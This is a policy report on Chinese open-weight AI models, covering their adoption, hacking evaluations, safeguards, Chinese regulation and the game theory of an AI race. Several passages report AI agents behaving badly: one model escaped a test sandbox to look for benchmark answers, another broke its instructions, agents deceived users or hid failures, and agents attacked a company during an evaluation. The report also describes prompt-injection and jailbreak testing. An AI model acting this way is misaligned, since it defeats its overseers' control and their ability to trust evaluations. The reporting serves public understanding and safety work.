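In November officials discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Days later the House committees published 12 recommendations, including creating an American open-weight initiative and barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of them. Disclosure would be incomplete because companies don't always know what they are using. Cursor's Composer 2 model, for example, was built on a version of Kimi, so Cursor's customers may have used a Chinese model without realising it.

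The committees compare the spread of Chinese models to that of Huawei, whose cheap equipment was used across small American phone networks until Congress paid $5 billion to remove it. The comparison is fair about how a cheap foreign product spreads, but less convincing about the cost of removal. Replacing a model means changing software, and even a deeply embedded model takes months to replace, far less than the years needed to replace equipment. An American alternative at a similar price would make switching easier still, and Meta, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI now offer open-weight models.

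### How other governments have responded

The first restrictions abroad targeted DeepSeek's app, which sends users' data to servers in China. Within weeks of R1's release in January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and Australia banned its products from federal government devices. A rule like Australia's is easy to enforce because a government controls its own devices, but it doesn't cover private companies that run DeepSeek's weights on their own servers.

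South Korea has restricted DeepSeek while trying to build its own models. Several ministries blocked DeepSeek in February 2025, and the privacy regulator suspended new downloads of the app until April. That summer the government chose LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage as national champions to build competitive Korean models. Three Korean models were trending on Hugging Face at the same time in February 2026.

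But building models without foreign components proved difficult. In January 2026 the South Korean government dropped Naver Cloud from the programme after finding that its model relied on a component from Alibaba's Qwen. The programme also uses foreign hardware. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 processors to the Korean government and Korean companies.

The Gulf states have relied on American chips. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That November the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent. G42 had earlier cut back its Chinese ties, including its use of Huawei equipment, to satisfy Washington. Yet in September 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning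 model built on the Chinese model Qwen and run on chips from the American company Cerebras.

K2 Think illustrates a problem for American export policy. An executive order from July 2025 told the Commerce Department to promote complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications, with federal help in financing them. The aim is to give countries that buy the whole package little reason to use Chinese technology. But American chips run Chinese models well, and those models' free weights are hard to compete with. Singapore's national AI programme also built a version of its Southeast Asian language model on Qwen, after basing earlier versions on models from Meta and Google.

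Governments also have reason to worry about depending on the United States, which can restrict chips and models at short notice. Cooper reports that use of Chinese models surged after the US government made Anthropic withdraw two of its models in June 2026. A downloaded model keeps working whatever the US or Chinese government decides.

### Research ties and the question of two blocs

Scientific collaboration offers longer-term evidence of whether countries are choosing sides. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) analysed nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021, plus 1.2 million other papers that cite them, to find which countries work together more than their size would predict.

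Simple counts can't answer that. In 2021 researchers in France wrote 198 joint papers with Italy and only 52 with Tunisia, but those 52 made up almost 15% of Tunisia's international papers, while the 198 were about 5% of Italy's. Gallo and colleagues therefore compared the real network with random ones in which each country kept, on average, the same number of partners and joint papers. The strength of a tie is then

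z = (observed joint papers − expected joint papers) / standard deviation,

and they counted a tie as significant if z averaged more than 2 over 2017–2021. They did the same for citations.

By this measure, the United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with only 17, mostly neighbours and countries with strong historical links such as Pakistan. The number of papers American and Chinese researchers wrote together grew, but more slowly than the two countries' total output would predict. This divergence goes back to the 2000s, so neither the US Justice Department's investigations of Chinese researchers, which began in 2018, nor the chip controls of 2022 can have started it.

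Among the 30 most productive countries, Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan moved closer to China and away from the United States. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both. These results show how ties changed rather than how close they ended up, and India still had a significant tie with the United States. Two alternative random models gave the same overall pattern. The data end before ChatGPT's release and omit most of what companies now keep secret.

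Research ties follow a very different pattern from the chip trade. Taiwan makes Nvidia's processors and South Korea makes much of the memory used with them, yet both were moving closer to China in research. South Korea also buys American chips, restricts a Chinese app in its ministries and funds its own models. Most countries other than the United States and China seem to be mixing suppliers, choosing whatever is best or cheapest for each purpose.

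They can do so because Chinese models run on American hardware. Hugging Face notes that Chinese developers increasingly release models with explicit support for Chinese chips. Huawei can't yet make enough chips to meet demand in China. If it could make enough to export, and future models ran much better on Chinese chips, choosing a model would also mean choosing a chip supplier, and two separate blocs would become much more likely.

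## How dangerous are Chinese models, and what is done about it?

Hacking is the best-measured danger from Chinese models. In July 2026 British and American government testers found Kimi K3 far weaker at hacking than the best American models, but a model that Z.ai announced the following month came much closer. Because Chinese companies publish the weights, they can't withdraw these models or control how people use them. China regulates in detail what chatbots may say to its public, but it has few binding rules on severe risks such as weapons or loss of control. Some Chinese laboratories have recently begun to take precautions.

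### The joint test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in the week after its launch. Their tests included ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in a part of Google's Chrome browser. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering a flaw to running arbitrary code on the target machine, the most serious outcome. NIST reported a score of 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 reached that last stage on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest American models reached it on an average of 20.

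The testers also had the model attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed points out, so Kimi K3 completed less than half the work on average. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models finished it in six and seven out of ten.

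One success in ten attempts says little about how reliable the model is. Statistically, it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. Ten attempts would also be cheap, since UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a full-length run on the same network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2.

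The simulation, however, had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, while failed attempts on a real network could alert defenders. Its designers also built in a route to the target and gave the model access to the network from the start. NIST therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems when someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

The assessment was also narrow. The way Kimi K3 was hosted limited which tests the institutes could run, and their overall hacking score for the model rests on ExploitBench alone. (Kimi K3's weakness at hacking may partly reflect distillation, since Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests and its public models would supply few examples to copy.)

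Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. As in CAISI's other tests, the American models ran without the outer safeguards their public versions have. The test therefore exaggerates the difference between what a criminal could get from Kimi K3 and from an ordinary subscription to an American model.

### GLM-5.3 and the narrowing gap

The July results were out of date by 14 August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's own comparisons of GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a version of Claude Fable 5 that has no hacking safeguards and that Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers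 say* (2026) reports other results from Anthropic and the security firm Irregular.

| Test | Who ran it | GLM-5.3 | American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | Z.ai | 54% | Mythos 5: 78% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | Z.ai | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |
| Attempts that produced a working attack | Anthropic | 12% | Mythos: 14% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios completed at least once | Irregular | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 |

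GLM-5.3 looks almost level with the American model in Anthropic's test but far behind it in Irregular's. Irregular's comparison is rough because it gave the two models different scenarios. Those scenarios require a model to carry out a long operation across several machines, while Anthropic's figure counts attacks on software vulnerabilities. The results suggest that GLM-5.3 is closer to the frontier at building a single attack than at running a whole campaign.

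Anthropic sells competing models and restricts access to its best hacking model, so it has an interest in showing that an open rival is dangerous. But government testers reached broadly similar conclusions. NIST called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

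### Biology, hijacking and disobedience

There is less evidence about other dangers. In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI asked sensitive questions about biology. The model answered fewer of them than other Chinese models did, but many more than the American models, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were right, so the result shows that GLM-5.2 has weaker safeguards than the American models, but not that it could help anyone make a biological weapon.

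In the same assessment, CAISI tested whether hidden instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents could trick GLM-5.2 into working for an attacker. None of the 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. An automated search eventually found new attacks that worked, but it took more attempts than with other open-weight models and fewer than with American closed ones. In September 2025, CAISI had found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on American models, so at least one Chinese developer seems to have made progress.

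Models can also break rules when no attacker is involved. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce computer code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach the right answers. In September Reuters counted at least 20 studies in which agents running on Chinese models deceived users, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions. During a test in Britain, Kimi K3 was looking for a benchmark's answers. It used a configuration error to reach the internet from a supposedly closed test environment, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), which records no direct harm.

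American models have caused more serious incidents. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a security evaluation. These cases suggest that the problem will grow in both countries as models get better at hacking, but they don't show that Chinese models are less obedient than American ones.

### Why open weights matter

UK AISI points out that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the control it would have over a closed model, including the chance to repair a failed safeguard. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still helps against casual misuse, but people with the weights can often reverse that training easily. CAISI therefore treats its safeguard results for open models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them.

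In the months between a closed model and an equally capable open one, defenders can use the closed model to find and repair flaws before attackers have a comparable tool without safeguards. UK AISI's estimate that open models trail by four to seven months comes from hacking tests, so it measures this gap directly. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic's researchers, describes using the time this way. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 arrived about four months later.

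Open models help defenders too. A hospital or a ministry can run one on its own machines without sending confidential code to a foreign company. Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off OpenAI's agents. Some safety research also depends on having the weights, including part of UK AISI's work.

Whether attackers or defenders benefit more depends on how quickly each can act. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while defenders have to install repairs across thousands of machines, some of which they can't easily switch off. When defenders have little time to act, attackers gain the most where software is old or hard to update. An equally capable American open-weight model would carry the same risk, but the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a few companies in Beijing and Hangzhou largely decide when these abilities become available to everyone.

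### Two attempts at a safer release

Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for more safety testing. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said this was probably the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It also planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users.

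Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone alter the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models. Someone running a private copy of GLM-5.3 can leave out the screening and monitoring that protect Z.ai's own service, so that only the model's training to refuse remains. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

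The two-week delay was still useful, because it gave Z.ai's security partners a chance to examine the model before attackers could. But defenders may need months, and the delay did nothing to limit what people could do with the model afterwards.

Moonshot tried to make the model itself less capable of hacking. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it removed hacking material from the training data and from the exercises used in reinforcement learning, while trying to preserve general programming skill, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). It also trained a version without these cuts for comparison. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models exploit real software flaws:

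| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of its improvement over its predecessor, Kimi K3, so it is still much better at hacking.

One reason is that much of hacking is programming. A model that can find and fix a subtle mistake in a large program already has much of the skill needed to exploit that mistake. The timing of the cuts probably also limited their effect, since leaving material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's additional training doesn't erase what Kimi K3 had already learned.

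Removing dangerous material from the training data is harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because teaching a model a missing ability takes more data and work than removing a refusal. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, tested this for biology by training fairly small models from the start without material relevant to biological weapons. The models did as well as ordinary ones on other subjects and resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in a question. The method probably suits biology better than hacking, because specialist facts about pathogens are easier to separate from general knowledge than security flaws are from programming.

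Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that raise the limit of what open models can do in hacking. By its own figures it succeeded, since the released version scored below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and the uncut version would have scored above it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) calls the company's account frank and unusual for a product launch. The weakness of this standard is that the least cautious developer sets the limit for all the cautious ones, because once any laboratory publishes a stronger model, the others can match it and still meet the standard.

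### What Chinese law controls

China's AI rules first focused on public speech. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, prohibit content that incites subversion or harms national unity, and require providers to uphold "core socialist values". They also cover discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. Public chatbots need a security assessment and registration before launch. The Cyberspace Administration had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025.

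A technical standard from February 2024 sets out how to do the assessment. The company needs at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some on Chinese politics and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. The company must also sample its training data and discard any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. Under the standard, developers should also watch for long-term risks such as self-replication and help with biological weapons, but there is no pass mark for these.

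Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Some labels must be visible to the user, and others are hidden in the file's data so that platforms can detect them. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, presents these rules and the 2023 measures as ways to reduce the risks of AI-generated content. Labels can help against fraud and fake videos, but not against a model that attacks a computer network.

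Political controls also affect foreign users. Developers can apply some of them as filters on their own services and train others into the weights, where they remain when someone downloads the model. CAISI measures their effect separately from hacking and biology capabilities, and it published a "CCP alignment score" for Kimi K2 Thinking alongside those of other models. The score is useful to people who want reliable answers about Taiwan, but it does not measure whether the model could help with an attack.

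Discussions of Chinese "AI safety" often mix safety and security. The Chinese word *anquan* means both, and officials use it for everything from political stability to the risk of a machine escaping human control. China's many rules on *anquan* are therefore poor evidence that it has strong rules on catastrophic risks.

The content rules could still become a basis for such rules, because they have given China a register of public AI services and officials who are used to checking models before launch. The assessment covers services offered to the public in China, so it would have to be extended to the publication of weights. It would also have to measure what a model can do as well as what it refuses to say. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most questions with an openly malicious purpose but none of the ten tasks that involved developing attacks, so checking whether a model refuses to answer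 questions is not enough.

### Rules on severe risks

The most detailed official Chinese document on severe risks is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025. Cybersecurity bodies wrote it under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China. It warns that AI could help people acquire nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and that future systems could escape human control. It also warns that open-source models can spread their flaws to everything built on them and make misuse easier. The framework proposes grading AI systems by how people use them, how capable they are and how widely they have spread. It is guidance, with no penalties for companies that ignore it.

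An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added the law's first article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, and to strengthening ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. This gives regulators a firmer legal basis for future rules. But the article sets no threshold above which a model counts as dangerous, and it doesn't require developers to test for hacking or biological risks.

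China's draft export control list from October 2026 is the closest it has come to a binding rule on severe misuse. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious software, InternetUA reports, citing Reuters. It would also restrict tools that find software vulnerabilities automatically. The ministry's reasons include the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure, the defence industry and important state systems. Moonshot announced its own cuts about a week after the draft came out, but it must have started planning them earlier, because it had already trained the model. It may have expected such rules or acted for its own reasons.

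An export rule would apply when technology leaves China, so it wouldn't stop a Chinese company from building a dangerous model or selling access to it at home.

### What the companies have promised and published

Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to define what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. They were supposed to publish their plans by the Paris summit in February 2025, but Zhipu did not.

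In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of commitments issued by the AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry body with close links to the government. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test models for dangerous behaviour before release and be more open about their safety work. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found these promises similar to those of Western companies. But the Chinese commitments are voluntary, and they don't require a company to say in advance which test result would make it stop.

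Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It defines "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", which a model must not cross. A model in the green zone, below the yellow line, can be deployed with routine monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. For a model in the red zone, the framework calls for suspending development or deployment.

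The laboratory then applied this framework to Chinese and American models. It tested for seven risks:

- hacking
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception and scheming
- uncontrolled AI research
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

No model crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory couldn't rule out that most belonged there for biology and chemistry too. No model reached the yellow zone for hacking, but that result is now far out of date because it came more than a year before GLM-5.3.

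Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework shows that Chinese researchers can define and test for severe risks much as their Western colleagues do. But the laboratory doesn't make the country's leading models, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and the other companies that do don't have to adopt its limits. DeepSeek's newer framework sets conditions for publishing weights, and it may matter more because DeepSeek has to decide whether to publish the weights of its own models.

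Chinese companies' reporting of test results has improved in 2026. According to CAISI, Z.ai reported no results on hacking, hijacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2 in June. Two months later, Z.ai published two sets of hacking scores for GLM-5.3. Moonshot's comparison went further, because it showed the effect of a precaution as well as the model's ability. But both disclosures concern hacking, and a high hacking score also helps advertise a model to security customers. Companies have less commercial reason to publish results on biology or loss of control.

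The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades companies from both countries on one scale. Its expert reviewers look at areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The *AI Safety Index* for winter 2025 gave these overall grades:

| Company | Country | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ |
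| Google DeepMind | United States/Britain | C |
| xAI | United States | D |
| Z.ai | China | D |
| Meta | United States | D |
| DeepSeek | China | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− |

The clearest divide is between the top three companies and the rest. Z.ai scored slightly higher than Meta, so American companies are not uniformly safer than Chinese ones. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of much more capable systems. The index depends heavily on what companies publish, which disadvantages those that do safety work quietly or report mainly to regulators. The grades also predate Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's cuts, and both companies would probably score somewhat better now.

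### Does Beijing take severe risks seriously?

There is good evidence that the Chinese government takes these dangers seriously. In February 2025 it added AI to its national emergency plan. Two months later Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that AI brought "unprecedented" risks, and called for early-warning and emergency response systems. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 discusses weapons and loss of control in terms that Western safety researchers would recognise. Chinese leaders also have a strong interest in preventing these dangers. Beijing values control too highly to want a system that escapes it, and malicious software made with an open Chinese model could hit Chinese power stations as easily as foreign ones.

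There is a stronger case that enforcement has lagged behind statements. Chinese regulators have shown they can act quickly on problems they consider important. The Cyberspace Administration said it had dealt with more than 3,500 offending AI products in the first few months of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse. The targets included unregistered chatbots and apps that swapped people's faces without consent. There is no comparable record of a regulator delaying or stopping a model because it was too good at hacking. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights with weak safeguards, despite having warned how capable the model was, regulators did not publicly object.

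Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Reuters that China's AI industry needed stronger checks and more safety testing. Su also described the leading laboratories as tightly governed and expected them to correct the problems. Such corrections are plausible because Chinese companies have strong reasons to respond to official pressure even when no law requires it. Regulators may also intervene privately, in which case the public record would show only part of what they do.

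The US testing framework is voluntary and leaves out open models, although the government has intervened directly against closed ones. Neither the United States nor China has a law requiring developers to test a model for severe risks before publishing its weights.

China's final export control list will be a good test of its priorities. The draft would make open-source products easier to export, including a model that exploits 81% of the flaws in a test. But such a model also works as an automated tool for exploiting vulnerabilities, which is close to the kind of technology the draft would restrict. The Ministry of Commerce would put a binding limit on one severe risk by requiring a licence to publish the weights of such models. If it exempts them, companies like Moonshot and Z.ai, which compete partly on the capability of their open models, will still decide whether to release them.

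## Does a smaller gap make cooperation more or less likely?

A smaller gap makes it riskier for either country to be careful on its own, but it also gives both more to gain from an agreement to be careful together. Which effect is stronger depends mainly on how dangerous each government thinks rushing is and how bad it thinks coming second would be. Simple game theory models show how these beliefs interact, but they can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

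### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

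Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win would be worth s(1 − e). The leader can raise its safety until these two are equal, which happens at

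s = Δ / e,

or at complete safety if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity, the leader's safety is only 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Doubling the lead would cut that to 60%, and so would halving the enmity.

A narrow lead is therefore dangerous in this model, but it also makes an agreement more valuable. With a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 and no agreement, the leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the follower's is 0.2. If both kept an agreement to be completely safe, they would get 1 and 0.5. But the follower could cheat by dropping its safety to just below 0.8, which would let it win and expect about 0.8. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader would be completely safe without any agreement, and the follower would gain nothing by cheating.

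Information also matters, in a surprising way. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster for two teams when µ is 1:

| What teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

A race is safest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close, has a reason to take more risks. By this reasoning, public benchmarks add to the danger because they give American and Chinese developers a rough idea of where they stand. But Armstrong and colleagues note that keeping results secret can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

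In the model, adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. With maximum enmity and no information, going from two teams to five raises it from 50% to 80%. This is a problem for applying the model to two countries, because companies within a country also compete with each other. OpenAI's closest rivals are Anthropic and Google, so a longer American lead over China wouldn't by itself reduce the competitive pressure on any of the three.

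### A worked example

In an illustrative game with invented numbers, two states each choose whether to test their AI systems thoroughly or to rush. A state gets 1 for leading, 0.7 for an even outcome and 0.4 for trailing, but both get 0 in a catastrophe. If only one state rushes, it leads. Each state that rushes adds an independent risk r of catastrophe.

| Choices | Payoffs at r = 0.1 | Payoffs at r = 0.4 |
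|---|---|---|
| Both test | 0.70 each | 0.70 each |
| One rushes | 0.90 for the state that rushes, 0.36 for the other | 0.60 for the state that rushes, 0.24 for the other |
| Both rush | 0.57 each | 0.25 each |

At r = 0.1, each state does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore rush and each gets 0.57, although each would have got 0.70 if both had tested. At r = 0.4, a state does better by testing if its rival tests, but slightly better by rushing if its rival rushes.

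More generally, rushing against a state that tests pays when 1 − r is more than 0.7, so when r is below 0.3. Rushing against a state that also rushes pays when

0.7(1 − r)² > 0.4(1 − r),

so when r is below about 0.43. Above that, testing always pays.

When r is between 0.3 and 0.43, reassurance alone can change a state's choice. At r = 0.35, a state does better to test if it thinks its rival is more than 42% likely to test. At r = 0.31, that threshold rises to 85%. Below 0.3, no amount of reassurance is enough, and an agreement would have to reward testing or punish rushing.

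Now suppose one state's lead is so secure that it will stay ahead whatever either side does. If its rival tests, the leader gets 1 by testing and only 1 − r by rushing, so rushing adds danger without any gain. The trailing state can't change its position by rushing either. Rushing is tempting only when the gap is narrow enough that it could change who leads. But a secure lead leaves the trailing state with 0.4 instead of the 0.7 it could get from an even outcome, so it has a strong reason to make the lead less secure.

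### Would a lead buy time for safety?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent both want the United States to stay ahead, for somewhat different reasons. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on making models safe. It also proposes that companies admit outside evaluators, that democracies then coordinate on standards and speed, and that they also try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also includes keeping export controls on China.

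Bessent treats America's AI lead mainly as a source of bargaining power and protection. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Bessent thought Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because America was ahead. AsiaOne reported that in November he called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

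The most serious objection is that America's lead is too short. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the lead. If the United States were six months ahead, for example, and China kept going at full speed, the United States could halve its pace for a year before China caught up, gaining six months. Anthropic argued in May that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting against chip smuggling and distillation, but that would still be less than Lifland thinks necessary.

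China might also slow down if the United States did, because its laboratories would have fewer American advances to follow. The United States could then slow down for longer, though nobody knows how much longer. Lifland's own fallback plan also relies on a lead. If China refused a deal, he would have the United States develop AI as slowly as it could without losing. A lead is therefore useful in case talks fail, even for people who think only an agreement can make AI safe.

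A leader also has to choose to use its lead for safety. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that the administration has said it wants global dominance but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would do what its makers intended. Amodei proposes requiring testing, outside evaluators and speed limits by law. Without such requirements, competition between American companies could use up any lead over China.

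The evidence for Bessent's bargaining claim is mixed. Beijing agreed to talk while it was behind, but the talks went further in the autumn, after Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had shown how close Chinese models were to American ones. The shrinking American lead evidently didn't end China's interest in talking. China's worries about AI could explain that interest equally well.

### What nuclear arms control teaches

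Some researchers expect near parity to make cooperation more likely, because both sides then have something to give up. Their usual example is the Cold War. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues compare two attempts to limit nuclear weapons. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it as a way to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded in the 1960s, once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

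Stafford and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, give a reason to doubt that a smaller gap helps. They modelled technology races and found that closely matched rivals were particularly dangerous. They also found that spending on safety can raise the overall risk, because it may encourage a state to deploy an immature system sooner.

These positions are easier to reconcile if cooperation depends more on mutual vulnerability than on equal strength. The United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union when they agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963, and about three times as many when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. The smaller Soviet arsenal was still enough to make nuclear war unacceptable to Washington. By analogy, China wouldn't need to match American models for both countries to want limits on AI, but both governments would need to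 believe that an AI disaster, wherever it began, would do them serious harm.

The Baruch Plan also suggests a problem with Amodei and Anthropic's approach. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. Anthropic said its goal was to "lock in" an American lead, and that such a lead would help it engage Chinese experts on safety. It might help with the experts, but Chinese leaders could well see an offer to cooperate on safety while keeping export controls as another Baruch Plan. The superpowers' arms treaties coexisted with trade restrictions too, as supporters can point out, but those treaties didn't require the weaker side to accept staying behind.

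Another lesson that applies to AI is that secrecy rarely protects a lead for long. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study Hatz also covers, points out that Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project despite its tight security. He concludes that delaying safety work until just before powerful AI arrives would be a mistake, because close rivals would leave little time for it.

The comparison fails in other ways. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is useful throughout the economy, so a country would lose far more by giving up AI capability. Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons from early on. Hiroshima showed everyone what an atomic bomb could do, and AI has had no equivalent. Arms-control negotiators could also count missiles and agree on a number, but nobody can measure AI capability that well, and estimates of Kimi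 K3's lag differ widely. Rendall and colleagues warn that such uncertainty could lead each side to expect to win a war.

### Is China in the race?

All of this assumes that both countries are racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, disputes that. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. They find that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to build superintelligence first. They also doubt that the United States has raced consistently, because it has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales.

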